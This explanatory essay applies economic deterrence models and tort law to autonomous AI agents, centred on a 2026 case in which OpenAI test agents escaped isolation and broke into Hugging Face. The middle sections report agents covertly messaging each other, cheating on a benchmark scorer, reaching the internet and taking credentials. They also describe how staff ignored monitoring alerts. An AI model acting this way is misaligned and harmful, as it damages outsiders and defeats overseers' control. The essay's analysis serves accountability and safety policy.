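# How markets, reputation and law deter the risky deployment of autonomous AI agents

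## How can an expected cost make a company more careful with an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans the steps towards it and acts through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Nobody programs these steps in advance. Unlike a chatbot, which answers in text, an agent can place an order, change code or send money. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), Interface's policy brief on liability for agents, attributes this ability to "scaffolding", software that connects a language model to web browsers, databases and other tools. When an agent goes wrong, the loss often falls on someone other than the company that sells, uses or tests it. Law and markets can put part of that loss back on the company. The prospect of bearing it may change what the company does before any harm occurs, an effect called deterrence.

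*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts a small case that shows who the parties are. In February 2025, Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs. Fowler had logged the agent in to his grocery account but had never authorised it to buy anything on its own, and OpenAI had built in a safeguard meant to prevent such purchases. OpenAI was the developer, the company that trains the model or builds the agent. Fowler was the deployer, the company or person that puts an agent to work. The case had no third party, meaning someone whom an agent harms and who has no contract with its developer or deployer. If Operator had got into a stranger's account and spent her money instead, she would have been a third party, with no say in the choice of agent and no subscription to cancel.

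Deploying an AI agent is risky when it carries a real chance of serious harm to other people. Releasing an agent to the public or connecting one to a business's payment system can carry that risk. Internal testing can too, and a developer that tests its own agent is also its deployer. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the leading AI companies run their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up their own research but also to test and monitor other models. A model with no customers can still reach outsiders through a network connection, as happened in July 2026 when agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

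### Why companies spend too little on safety

A company that delays a launch for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, but part of the benefit, a smaller chance of harm, goes to people who will never pay the company anything. If the company weighs only its own costs and gains, it will skip some precautions that are worth more than they cost.

Without liability, a firm's incentive to be careful depends on who the victims are. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economic theory, compares customers with strangers. Customers who can see how dangerous each firm's product is will add their expected losses to its price and buy the product with the lowest total, so a careless firm loses sales even without liability. If customers know only the average danger across all firms, a careful firm can't charge more than a careless one, and in the model, firms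 that face no liability spend nothing on care. Strangers don't buy the product, so their expected losses don't affect the price the firm can charge. Buyers of AI agents probably resemble the customers who know only the average, since few of them can test an agent's behaviour before they rely on it. Third parties harmed by an agent are in the same position as the strangers.

Four pressures can fill the gap, and each depends on different people. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, requires a victim or a government to bring a case and a court to order payment. Mandatory incident reporting requires a regulator to act on the company's account of what went wrong. Reputation depends on customers and investors hearing about the incident and taking their money elsewhere. Insurers can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. But insurance can also make a company less careful, a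 problem economists call moral hazard, because the company has less reason to prevent a loss that its insurer will pay for.

These pressures can work separately. In April 2025 a customer-service bot at Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, told users that company policy allowed one device per subscription. The bot had made the policy up. Many users cancelled, and Haykel reports that the chief executive apologised, issued refunds and promised to label AI-written replies. The users imposed this cost on Cursor by leaving, which third parties cannot do because they are not customers.

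### The deterrence condition

In Shavell's basic model, a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending rises, but each further dollar reduces it by less than the one before. If the accident causes harm h, society's total expected cost is x + p(x)h, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. A firm that always pays for all the harm it causes faces the same sum, so it chooses the same level of care.

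Real companies do not always pay. In Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, two things dilute the incentive: the victim may never sue, and the company may be unable to pay in full. It also has losses of its own, which no court imposes. For a single safeguard, these changes turn the model into a simple test. A company buys the safeguard if

B < Δp × (q × D + R)

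B is the cost of the safeguard, and Δp is the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm. The chance that somebody makes the company pay is q, and D is the amount it would then pay. R is the company's own losses from the incident, such as repairs and lost business. For society, the safeguard is worth buying if B is less than Δp multiplied by the total harm.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2m and cuts the chance of a $500m harm from 2% to 1%. It reduces society's expected harm by 1% of $500m, or $5m, which is more than it costs. If the company has a 30% chance of having to pay for the harm in full and would suffer no losses of its own, its expected saving is 1% × 30% × $500m, or $1.5m, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. If the harm would also cause the company $50m of its own losses, the expected saving rises to $2m and the safeguard just pays for itself. If those losses would be more than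 $50m, the company gains by buying it.

On the same figures, if the company had no losses of its own, it would buy the safeguard only if its chance of paying in full were above 40%. A company certain to pay, but only up to $150m, would value the safeguard at $1.5m, the same as the company with a 30% chance of paying everything. A contract that limits damages can therefore make a company less careful, just as a victim who never sues can, and to the same degree. So can a lack of assets, which makes a company what lawyers call judgment-proof.

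The company's own losses, R, are not multiplied by q, the chance that it pays damages. If q is 30%, $50m of those losses affects the decision as much as $167m of possible damages. Reputation may therefore be a strong deterrent where liability is weak. But R has no fixed relation to the harm done, whereas damages, at least in principle, depend on the victim's loss. Lost business depends on publicity and how easily customers can switch, so a trivial but funny failure may cost a company more than a serious one that nobody hears about. A duty to report incidents can raise both q and R, because people can't sue or leave over an event they don't know about.

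B should also be read broadly, to include lost time as well as money, and delay matters more when rivals are about to launch. Ramakrishnan cites a lawsuit by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after an OpenAI chatbot allegedly encouraged him. The family alleges that OpenAI brought a model's launch forward to beat Google by one day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. These are allegations about a chatbot, but the incentive they describe applies to agents too, because competition can make the same safeguard more burdensome.

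### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

Tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without having a contract, has two main liability rules. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it did not. Ramakrishnan describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law.

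The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947) in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. He reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour that broke away from a New York pier in January 1944, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. Had he been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat. Because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, Hand held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

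When the Hand formula is applied to one added safeguard, P is how much the safeguard lowers the probability of harm. In the example above, P × L is $5m and B is $2m, so a company that goes without the safeguard is negligent. The Hand formula resembles the deterrence condition, but a court uses it to judge what the company should have done, so it leaves out q and R. The deterrence condition predicts what a self-interested company will do. Much of the trouble with AI agents arises when a precaution is clearly worth taking but the company still saves money by omitting it.

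Shavell shows that strict liability and negligence both lead to the right level of care in the simplest model, where every victim recovers in full. A strictly liable company takes care because it pays for every accident. Under negligence, a company takes care because it pays nothing if it meets the court's standard. The worked example held q fixed at 30%, which suits strict liability, where a safeguard makes an accident less likely but offers no defence if one happens. The incentive can be surprisingly strong under negligence, because the safeguard can also lower q. A company that goes without it expects to pay 2% × 30% × $500m, or $3m. A company that buys it for $2m expects to pay nothing for accidents, provided the court accepts that it took due care, so the safeguard is worth buying.

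The proviso matters a lot because a court must work out what care was due and then find out what the company did. Shavell points out that the negligence standard leaves out any kind of care a court cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. For an agent, an example might be how attentively staff watched a test run. If a court could not tell a careful company from a careless one, buying the safeguard would barely change q, and the company would be back to saving $1.5m.

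In Shavell's account, negligence has another weakness, which is that it can allow too much of a risky activity. Suppose that after the company buys a $2m safeguard, a 1% chance of a $500m harm remains, or $5m in expected losses. If the deployment would earn the company $4m before it pays for the safeguard, society loses by it, because the safeguard and the expected harm together cost $7m. Under strict liability, a company certain to have to pay for any harm would drop the project, but under negligence it would buy the safeguard, owe nothing for any harm that followed and keep $2m.

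Ramakrishnan disputes how much this counts against negligence. A court can treat releasing a dangerous model as careless in itself, much as a Pennsylvania court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm from their models although they cannot collect all the benefit, which may push them to withhold useful functions. In later work that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell answers this kind of objection by proposing to combine strict liability with a subsidy for the benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could design one. A general subsidy would not reduce a developer's incentive to block a particular answer that might lead to a lawsuit, and a subsidy precise enough to do so would require the government to decide which capabilities developers should offer in which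 circumstances. His doubt seems well founded for general-purpose systems, but it is weaker for an agent that does one narrow job, because the benefits mostly go to customers who pay for them.

### Liability compared with safety regulation

A government can require a precaution and penalise any company that omits it, before any harm occurs. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors that determine whether this works better than holding companies liable after harm: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

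For AI agents, these factors do not all favour the same approach. Developers know far more than officials about how their systems behave, which favours liability because it lets developers choose the precautions. Cost also favours liability when accidents are rare, since courts spend money only after harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) explains in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong.

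A company has less reason to be careful if it might escape a lawsuit. Interface notes that people may not know they are dealing with an agent, and that several companies may have supplied the model, the scaffolding and the interface, so a victim may struggle to show whose failure caused the harm. Some possible harms would also cost more than any developer could pay. A rule requiring a test before release can still bind a company that no victim will sue, provided somebody enforces it.

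Shavell concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment need direct limits through regulation. AI agents can create both kinds of risk. Liability seems suited to an unwanted grocery order, but an agent able to attack a hospital's computers seems to need direct limits. In Shavell's companion model, neither method reduces risk appropriately on its own, because regulators lack knowledge and liability is diluted, so using both is generally better. Mandatory incident reporting already combines them, because a statute requires the report, which deters carelessness partly through the lawsuits and lost customers that may follow.

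### What the model takes for granted

The deterrence condition assumes that a company can foresee the risk and estimate it reasonably well. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a textbook chapter, explains that people who underestimate the probability of an accident take too little care and people who overestimate it take too much. If the company in the example wrongly believed that its safeguard cut the risk from 0.2% to 0.1%, it would value the safeguard at $0.5m and refuse it, even if it were certain to pay for the whole harm. Such mistakes are likely with AI agents because they choose their own steps in settings their developers never tested. Unexpected harm can also lower q, since a negligence claim usually requires harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

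Liability may even make companies less informed. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the harm their work may cause. This especially worries him with AI because so much of the relevant expertise is inside those companies. It is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation that requires developers to look for risks and empowers independent experts to check that they have.

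The other assumption is that companies respond to expected costs once they see them. Ramakrishnan considers this most plausible for sophisticated businesses, and thinks that even imperfectly rational ones will respond when the stakes are very large. Under a negligence rule, he writes, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that testing at least as well as the best in the industry offers some protection from a ruinous judgment. Strict liability would remove that argument and, he suggests, leave more of the decision to business staff and programmers, who may be less alert to legal risk.

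## What did the Hugging Face break-in cost OpenAI, and what did it change?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face had no part in the test, though OpenAI was one of its customers. Both companies have published accounts of the break-in, and journalists have put figures on the cost of some of the consequences. The case is therefore an unusually good check on whether a developer takes care because it expects to pay for harm.

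### How a test became a break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need, so it left off protections built into its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no known solution.

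In May, while OpenAI was training a group of research models, one of which later led the break-in, agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both late that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to the agents' message board but let the test continue. On 4 July the agents' activity disabled an internal software service. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

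Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model was behind the agent (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were involved. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. Its staff connected their own agents to the break-in on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day.

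This sequence affects q, the chance that somebody makes the company pay. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, but it learned from OpenAI whose agents were responsible. It might have found out anyway, since it had already brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. But a victim cannot sue a company it cannot identify, and a developer that keeps poor records of its agents' actions may never discover that they caused harm, so it cannot tell the victim. Weak monitoring can therefore lower q while also making harm more likely.

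### What the outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found when they studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within about four hours, the agents had found a general way to produce ExploitGym's answers. In their written reasoning, they most often said the attack was meant to show them how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had got by cheating, rather than to get the answers themselves. According to OpenAI, its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found an answer, so the break-in could not have improved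 any score.

METR and Redwood took no payment, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, not the quality of the safeguards, the extent of the damage or the plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators therefore did not examine whether OpenAI had been negligent.

### The other organisations

Hugging Face suffered the most serious intrusion, but many other organisations had smaller ones. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that during the same incident the agents had used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. The company then searched its records of earlier training and testing for similar behaviour.

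Outside researchers reported some of the agents' behaviour before OpenAI did. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. A few days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported more cases that outside researchers had found.

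By late September OpenAI was notifying affected organisations in batches. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) counts more than 100 notices by 26 September. OpenAI also apologised to Australia, where its models had accessed four agencies in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). Other cases were much less serious. The incidents summarised in *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) include what OpenAI calls "agent spam", unwanted posts that somebody has to clean up. A website owner who spends an afternoon deleting them is unlikely to hire a lawyer, so a company can cause many such losses without paying for any of them.

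### Who bore the costs

The immediate clean-up fell to Hugging Face. It closed the flaws that the agents had used, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists, while its own staff worked around the clock. It also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). The agents had scattered pieces of test code across its systems, and staff rebuilt any machine where they could not tell this code from genuinely malicious code. Hugging Face's disclosure does not state the cost of the work. OpenAI's accounts mention technical cooperation and access to its models for defensive use, but no payment.

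OpenAI's own clean-up was mainly an investigation of what its agents had done. In early August its staff told Black Hat, a security conference, that they had used 3 million hours of processing time on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and had examined more than 7 billion logs. In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026), three infrastructure experts valued that processing time at between $4m and $15m, depending on the type of chip. OpenAI may not have spent any extra money, because it could have taken the processing time from its existing research budget. In that case, the chips would have done less research. The work continued after August, and *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes a review of about 50 petabytes of data.

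Even the top estimate of $15m for the investigation would justify only a modest precaution. If better monitoring had cut the chance of the break-in by 10 percentage points, it would have saved OpenAI an expected $1.5m, which is not much for a company with a release date to meet.

Delay probably cost more. OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and postponed a model called Astra. It has acknowledged "significant cost and delays" without giving a figure. OpenAI stopped voluntarily, and much of the delay went into better safeguards, so in the deterrence condition this cost belongs partly under B, the cost of taking care, and only partly under R, the company's own losses. But a developer that expects it would have to halt research after a serious incident has reason to count that halt among its losses in advance.

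Officials also added to OpenAI's costs, because responding to inquiries and lawsuits takes paid legal work even if no court orders a payment. In August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In September Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with questions about the agents and about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing. California sued OpenAI in November.

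The largest loss might have come from investors. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, and in August Forlini predicted that its handling of the incident would probably affect the opening price. There is no published evidence so far that the break-in lowered OpenAI's valuation, delayed the listing, or led to a loss of customers or revenue. At first customers had little direct reason to leave, because the break-in affected neither their data nor the products they used. They had more reason in late September, when OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services and that it was removing user images from hosting sites.

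### Why Hugging Face asked for computing power

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, first praised OpenAI's cooperation. About a week later he publicly demanded the agents' full records, so that researchers everywhere could study them, and $100m worth of computing power, so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against similar attacks. He did not sue, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* points out that nothing compelled OpenAI to agree.

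Neither demand was a request for compensation in the usual sense. Delangue did not tie the $100m to Hugging Face's repair costs, and other developers would have shared the benefit. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earned a 70% margin on computing, so if Delangue meant list prices, $100m worth of computing power would have cost OpenAI about $30m to supply.

Hugging Face had several plausible reasons to ask instead of sue. A lawsuit might have ended the technical cooperation it needed, and would have set it against one of its own customers. The law was also uncertain. Delangue called the break-in the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, while some security researchers blamed OpenAI for failing to isolate its test environment properly. The Next Web suggests that if a badly configured test was the cause, OpenAI owed an apology and not a fund. But a badly configured test would probably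 help the victim more in a negligence claim, because it is an ordinary failure of care, while an unprecedented attack is harder to call foreseeable. Delangue's account was therefore a stronger argument for collective action by the industry than for damages.

OpenAI had publicly accepted neither demand by the end of July (TechSpot, 2026). It later gave transcripts to METR and Redwood and published extracts, but not the complete set that Delangue wanted. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to its models. It does not appear to have promised the $100m. Neither Hugging Face nor any other affected organisation seems to have sued over the break-in by early December 2026, though one still could. OpenAI is not known to have paid Hugging Face any damages.

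### The warnings before the break-in

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times revealed the exchange on 29 September, and Business Standard reprinted the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

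The newspaper's reporters saw the messages, which makes this better evidence than recollection alone. It is unclear exactly what the employees proposed and whether it would have stopped the agents. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, but that it needed to improve faster.

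OpenAI's own analysis suggests that the missing precaution would have been effective. The company already used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct during much of its training, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software knowing what the agents had done. Still, staff could have monitored the tests without changing what they measured, whereas restoring all the protections of a public product could have defeated the purpose of showing what the models can do without them.

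The executives may have understood the danger and judged the delay worse. If so, a greater chance of having to pay for the harm might have changed their reply. But they may instead have thought a break-out too unlikely to worry about, in which case larger damages would have done little until somebody corrected their estimate. Some evidence supports the second reading, because the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. A company cannot weigh a risk properly when its decision-makers are not in contact with the people who know about it.

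### What OpenAI changed

On 18 August OpenAI announced stricter security for its research, with closer monitoring and stronger isolation of test environments. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for parts of OpenAI's training. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, its internal policy for responding to dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026).

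One new rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If they are still unsure, they must stop a test that they could previously have let run. OpenAI also requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with software tools. It is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task looks impossible.

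It is hard to say how much of this the break-in caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but eight days later it described the measures as a response to both the break-in and Astra's abilities. It had separately concluded that Astra might pose a critical cybersecurity risk, and its existing policy committed it to pausing development at that point. Some of the pause would therefore probably have happened even without the break-in.

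Other events cast doubt on how deep the change went. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and described this as streamlining before the share listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its investigation of the break-in. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, and it does not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. The dismissed employees also say their former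 colleagues are now afraid to speak up. If they are right, staff may not raise the alarm about the next problem.

A postponed launch is stronger evidence of changed priorities than a new policy, because it loses the company time against its rivals. 杨 notes that OpenAI suspended the release of GPT-6.1 in September, and Reuters reported that the model had fallen short in internal safety tests. The employees said executives had earlier refused to let monitoring slow a release.

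### Deterrence or correction?

The case that deterrence worked before the break-in is weak. OpenAI took some care by isolating and testing the environment and repairing the service that failed in July. But it did not run its monitoring software on the tests, and it restarted them after an outage it did not fully understand. If its executives feared lawsuits or lost customers then, they did not fear them enough to accept a delay.

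The changes that followed look more like correction. They may still deter the next incident, because OpenAI now knows better how likely a break-out is and how much trouble it brings. But a company that cared about outsiders and had simply learned that its tests were unsafe might have made the same changes, and nothing published so far distinguishes between the two motives. Companies can also learn from an incident that brought them no penalty, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three similar cases. Anthropic too may have been worried about the harm an undiscovered incident would do to it.

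OpenAI's disclosures are more suggestive because, whatever the law required it to report, it was quicker to speak when the public already knew that something had happened. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and OpenAI admitted responsibility a day later. Nobody outside the company had yet drawn attention to the posts on the German wiki, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI stayed quiet about them for weeks. The wiki episode was much less serious, which may explain part of the difference.

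## Who is legally responsible when an AI agent harms a stranger?

No court appears to have ruled on who must pay when an autonomous AI agent causes a loss, according to a Solicitors Journal article that looked at decisions from several common-law countries. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older rules, and an invented case helps to show where this is difficult.

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to cut its cloud-storage bill. The developer trained the model and built the agent. The retailer is the deployer, and the employee who types the instruction is the user. The agent finds a password that a contractor left in a shared file, uses it to enter a dental clinic's servers, and deletes the clinic's records as unused data. The clinic has never dealt with the retailer or the developer. It spends $60,000 restoring its systems and loses $240,000 of income while it is closed. A laboratory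 that makes crowns for the clinic loses $50,000 of orders.

The clinic can't sue the agent. In most countries only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can owe duties or pay damages. Courts therefore look to the people behind the software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which concerned a trading program that had made trades at about 250 times the market rate, the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's when writing the program. That test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to an AI agent because its developers don't decide in advance what it will do.

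Lawyers in Singapore and the UK examined the problem in 2026. In May, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, which summarises discussions among more than 20 members of the country's legal community. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law, published a legal statement on AI harms. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts and practitioners have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting of the AI statement.

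Both groups thought that existing law could deal with many cases, mainly through contract and negligence. A contract between the retailer and the developer may determine which of them ultimately bears the loss. The clinic is not a party to that contract and generally cannot enforce it or be bound by it, so its main recourse is a negligence claim.

### Proving negligence

The clinic must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss of a kind that the law compensates.

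A duty is easiest to establish against the retailer, which chose to give the agent the power to delete files. The developer's liability depends on what it built. Whittaker summarises the taskforce's view as being that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with a narrow purpose. The developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build, is usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If one company had trained the model and another had turned it into a storage agent, the second would be more likely to be liable.

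This division may weaken deterrence where it could do the most good. IMDA points out that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's basic behaviour, but know little about how people will use it. A company further along the chain knows the use but has less control over the behaviour. Contracts can also shift liability to deployers. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) describes a model developer that excludes liability for a customer's deployment. In September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent harm.

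Breach, the failure to take reasonable care, can be an ordinary mistake. The retailer kept a password where it did not belong and let software delete files without approval, and a court can judge both without knowing how the model works. Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care means when the deployer can't fully predict how a system will behave. Part of the answer must be limiting what the system can reach, because that protects outsiders whatever the agent does.

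The developer's carelessness is harder to prove, because the developer holds the records of how it tested the agent. The Singapore group thought cost, time and trade secrecy would often stop a claimant from establishing the facts. Ramakrishnan calls this the proof-of-breach problem. He expects people harmed by egregious behaviour will usually find enough evidence to reach a jury. But the expense and uncertainty reduce the settlements they can get, and may deter them from suing. In the deterrence condition, this lowers both q, the chance that somebody makes the company pay, and D, the amount it then pays. In a $300,000 case, expert evidence about a model's training could cost much of what the clinic stood to win.

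To prove causation, the clinic must show that it would not have been harmed without the carelessness. Suppose the clinic argues that the developer should have made the agent ask for approval before deleting anything. The developer will reply that the employee would have clicked "yes" anyway. The clinic must then prove that the approval step would more likely than not have prevented the deletion. If the step would have prevented only 40% of such deletions, the clinic recovers nothing, and neither does anyone else in its position. Liability therefore gives the developer no reason to add the step, even though it would prevent some of the accidents.

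*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this problem with medical malpractice, where the effect of proper treatment on a patient's recovery may be uncertain. Some American courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of a better outcome. The same approach would give the clinic 40% of its loss, and over many cases the developer would pay for about as much harm as its omission had caused.

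English courts made a different exception in *Fairchild*, where several employers had exposed their workers to asbestos and nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the workers' cancer. The House of Lords allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the risk, though courts have kept this exception within narrow limits. The taskforce sees no particular difficulty with causation in most AI cases and cites *Fairchild* as one way to handle the hard ones. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability*, the final statement adds an analysis of "material contribution", under which a defendant can be liable for contributing to damage that it might not have caused alone. That could help someone harmed by several suppliers' combined failures.

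The European Commission's draft AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused what the system did. The EU has since scrapped the proposal, as the law firm Ashurst notes, so negligence claims in Europe still depend on each country's own rules of proof.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Hardly anyone could have predicted that this agent would find this password, but it is easy to foresee that software able to delete files might delete the wrong ones. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion that courts use the broader description, because agents' departures from what people intended are foreseeable as a class. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but thinks it leaves open how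 to divide fault among several parties.

Past incidents should make foreseeability easier to prove. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody expected agents to leave a test and break into another company. Since the Hugging Face break-in, that argument is much weaker for every developer, including those whose own agents have never done such a thing. Some harm will still surprise everyone, and if every company took proper precautions, negligence law leaves the victim to pay for it. The Singapore group left open who should pay in such cases.

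### Can a company blame the AI?

In California, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue as a defence that the system "autonomously caused" the harm. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), usually called AB 316, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In the example, the rule would apply to the developer, the retailer and the employee.

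AB 316 does not make anyone liable without fault. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. The developer could tell a jury that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent entering the clinic's servers, but not that it is free of responsibility because the agent chose to enter them. Both arguments rest on the same facts, so courts may struggle to distinguish them.

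*California eliminates the autonomous AI defense*, a commentary on Mondaq, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The prohibition probably serves mainly to stop every company in the chain from blaming the AI and leaving the victim with nobody to sue, though the companies can still blame one another.

### Losses that negligence law often leaves out

Negligence law readily compensates people for injury, property damage and the income they lose as a result. It often refuses to compensate purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Ramakrishnan explains that American law recognises a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances. English law generally requires a "special relationship" between the parties, as Pinsent Masons observed when the taskforce's statement was still a draft, and strangers rarely have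 one.

The laboratory would normally recover none of its $50,000, however careless the retailer had been, because the agent damaged nothing that the laboratory owned. Judges have long feared that without a limit like this, a single mistake could expose a defendant to claims from everyone whose business suffered.

The clinic's own claim is less certain, because it may depend on whether deleted records count as damaged property. The clinic can seek the full $300,000 if they do, but may get nothing if they don't. Agents work mostly with data, accounts and payments, so this distinction could decide a large share of the claims against their makers and users. It also gives a company less reason to guard against an agent that empties a stranger's account than against one that breaks a stranger's machine.

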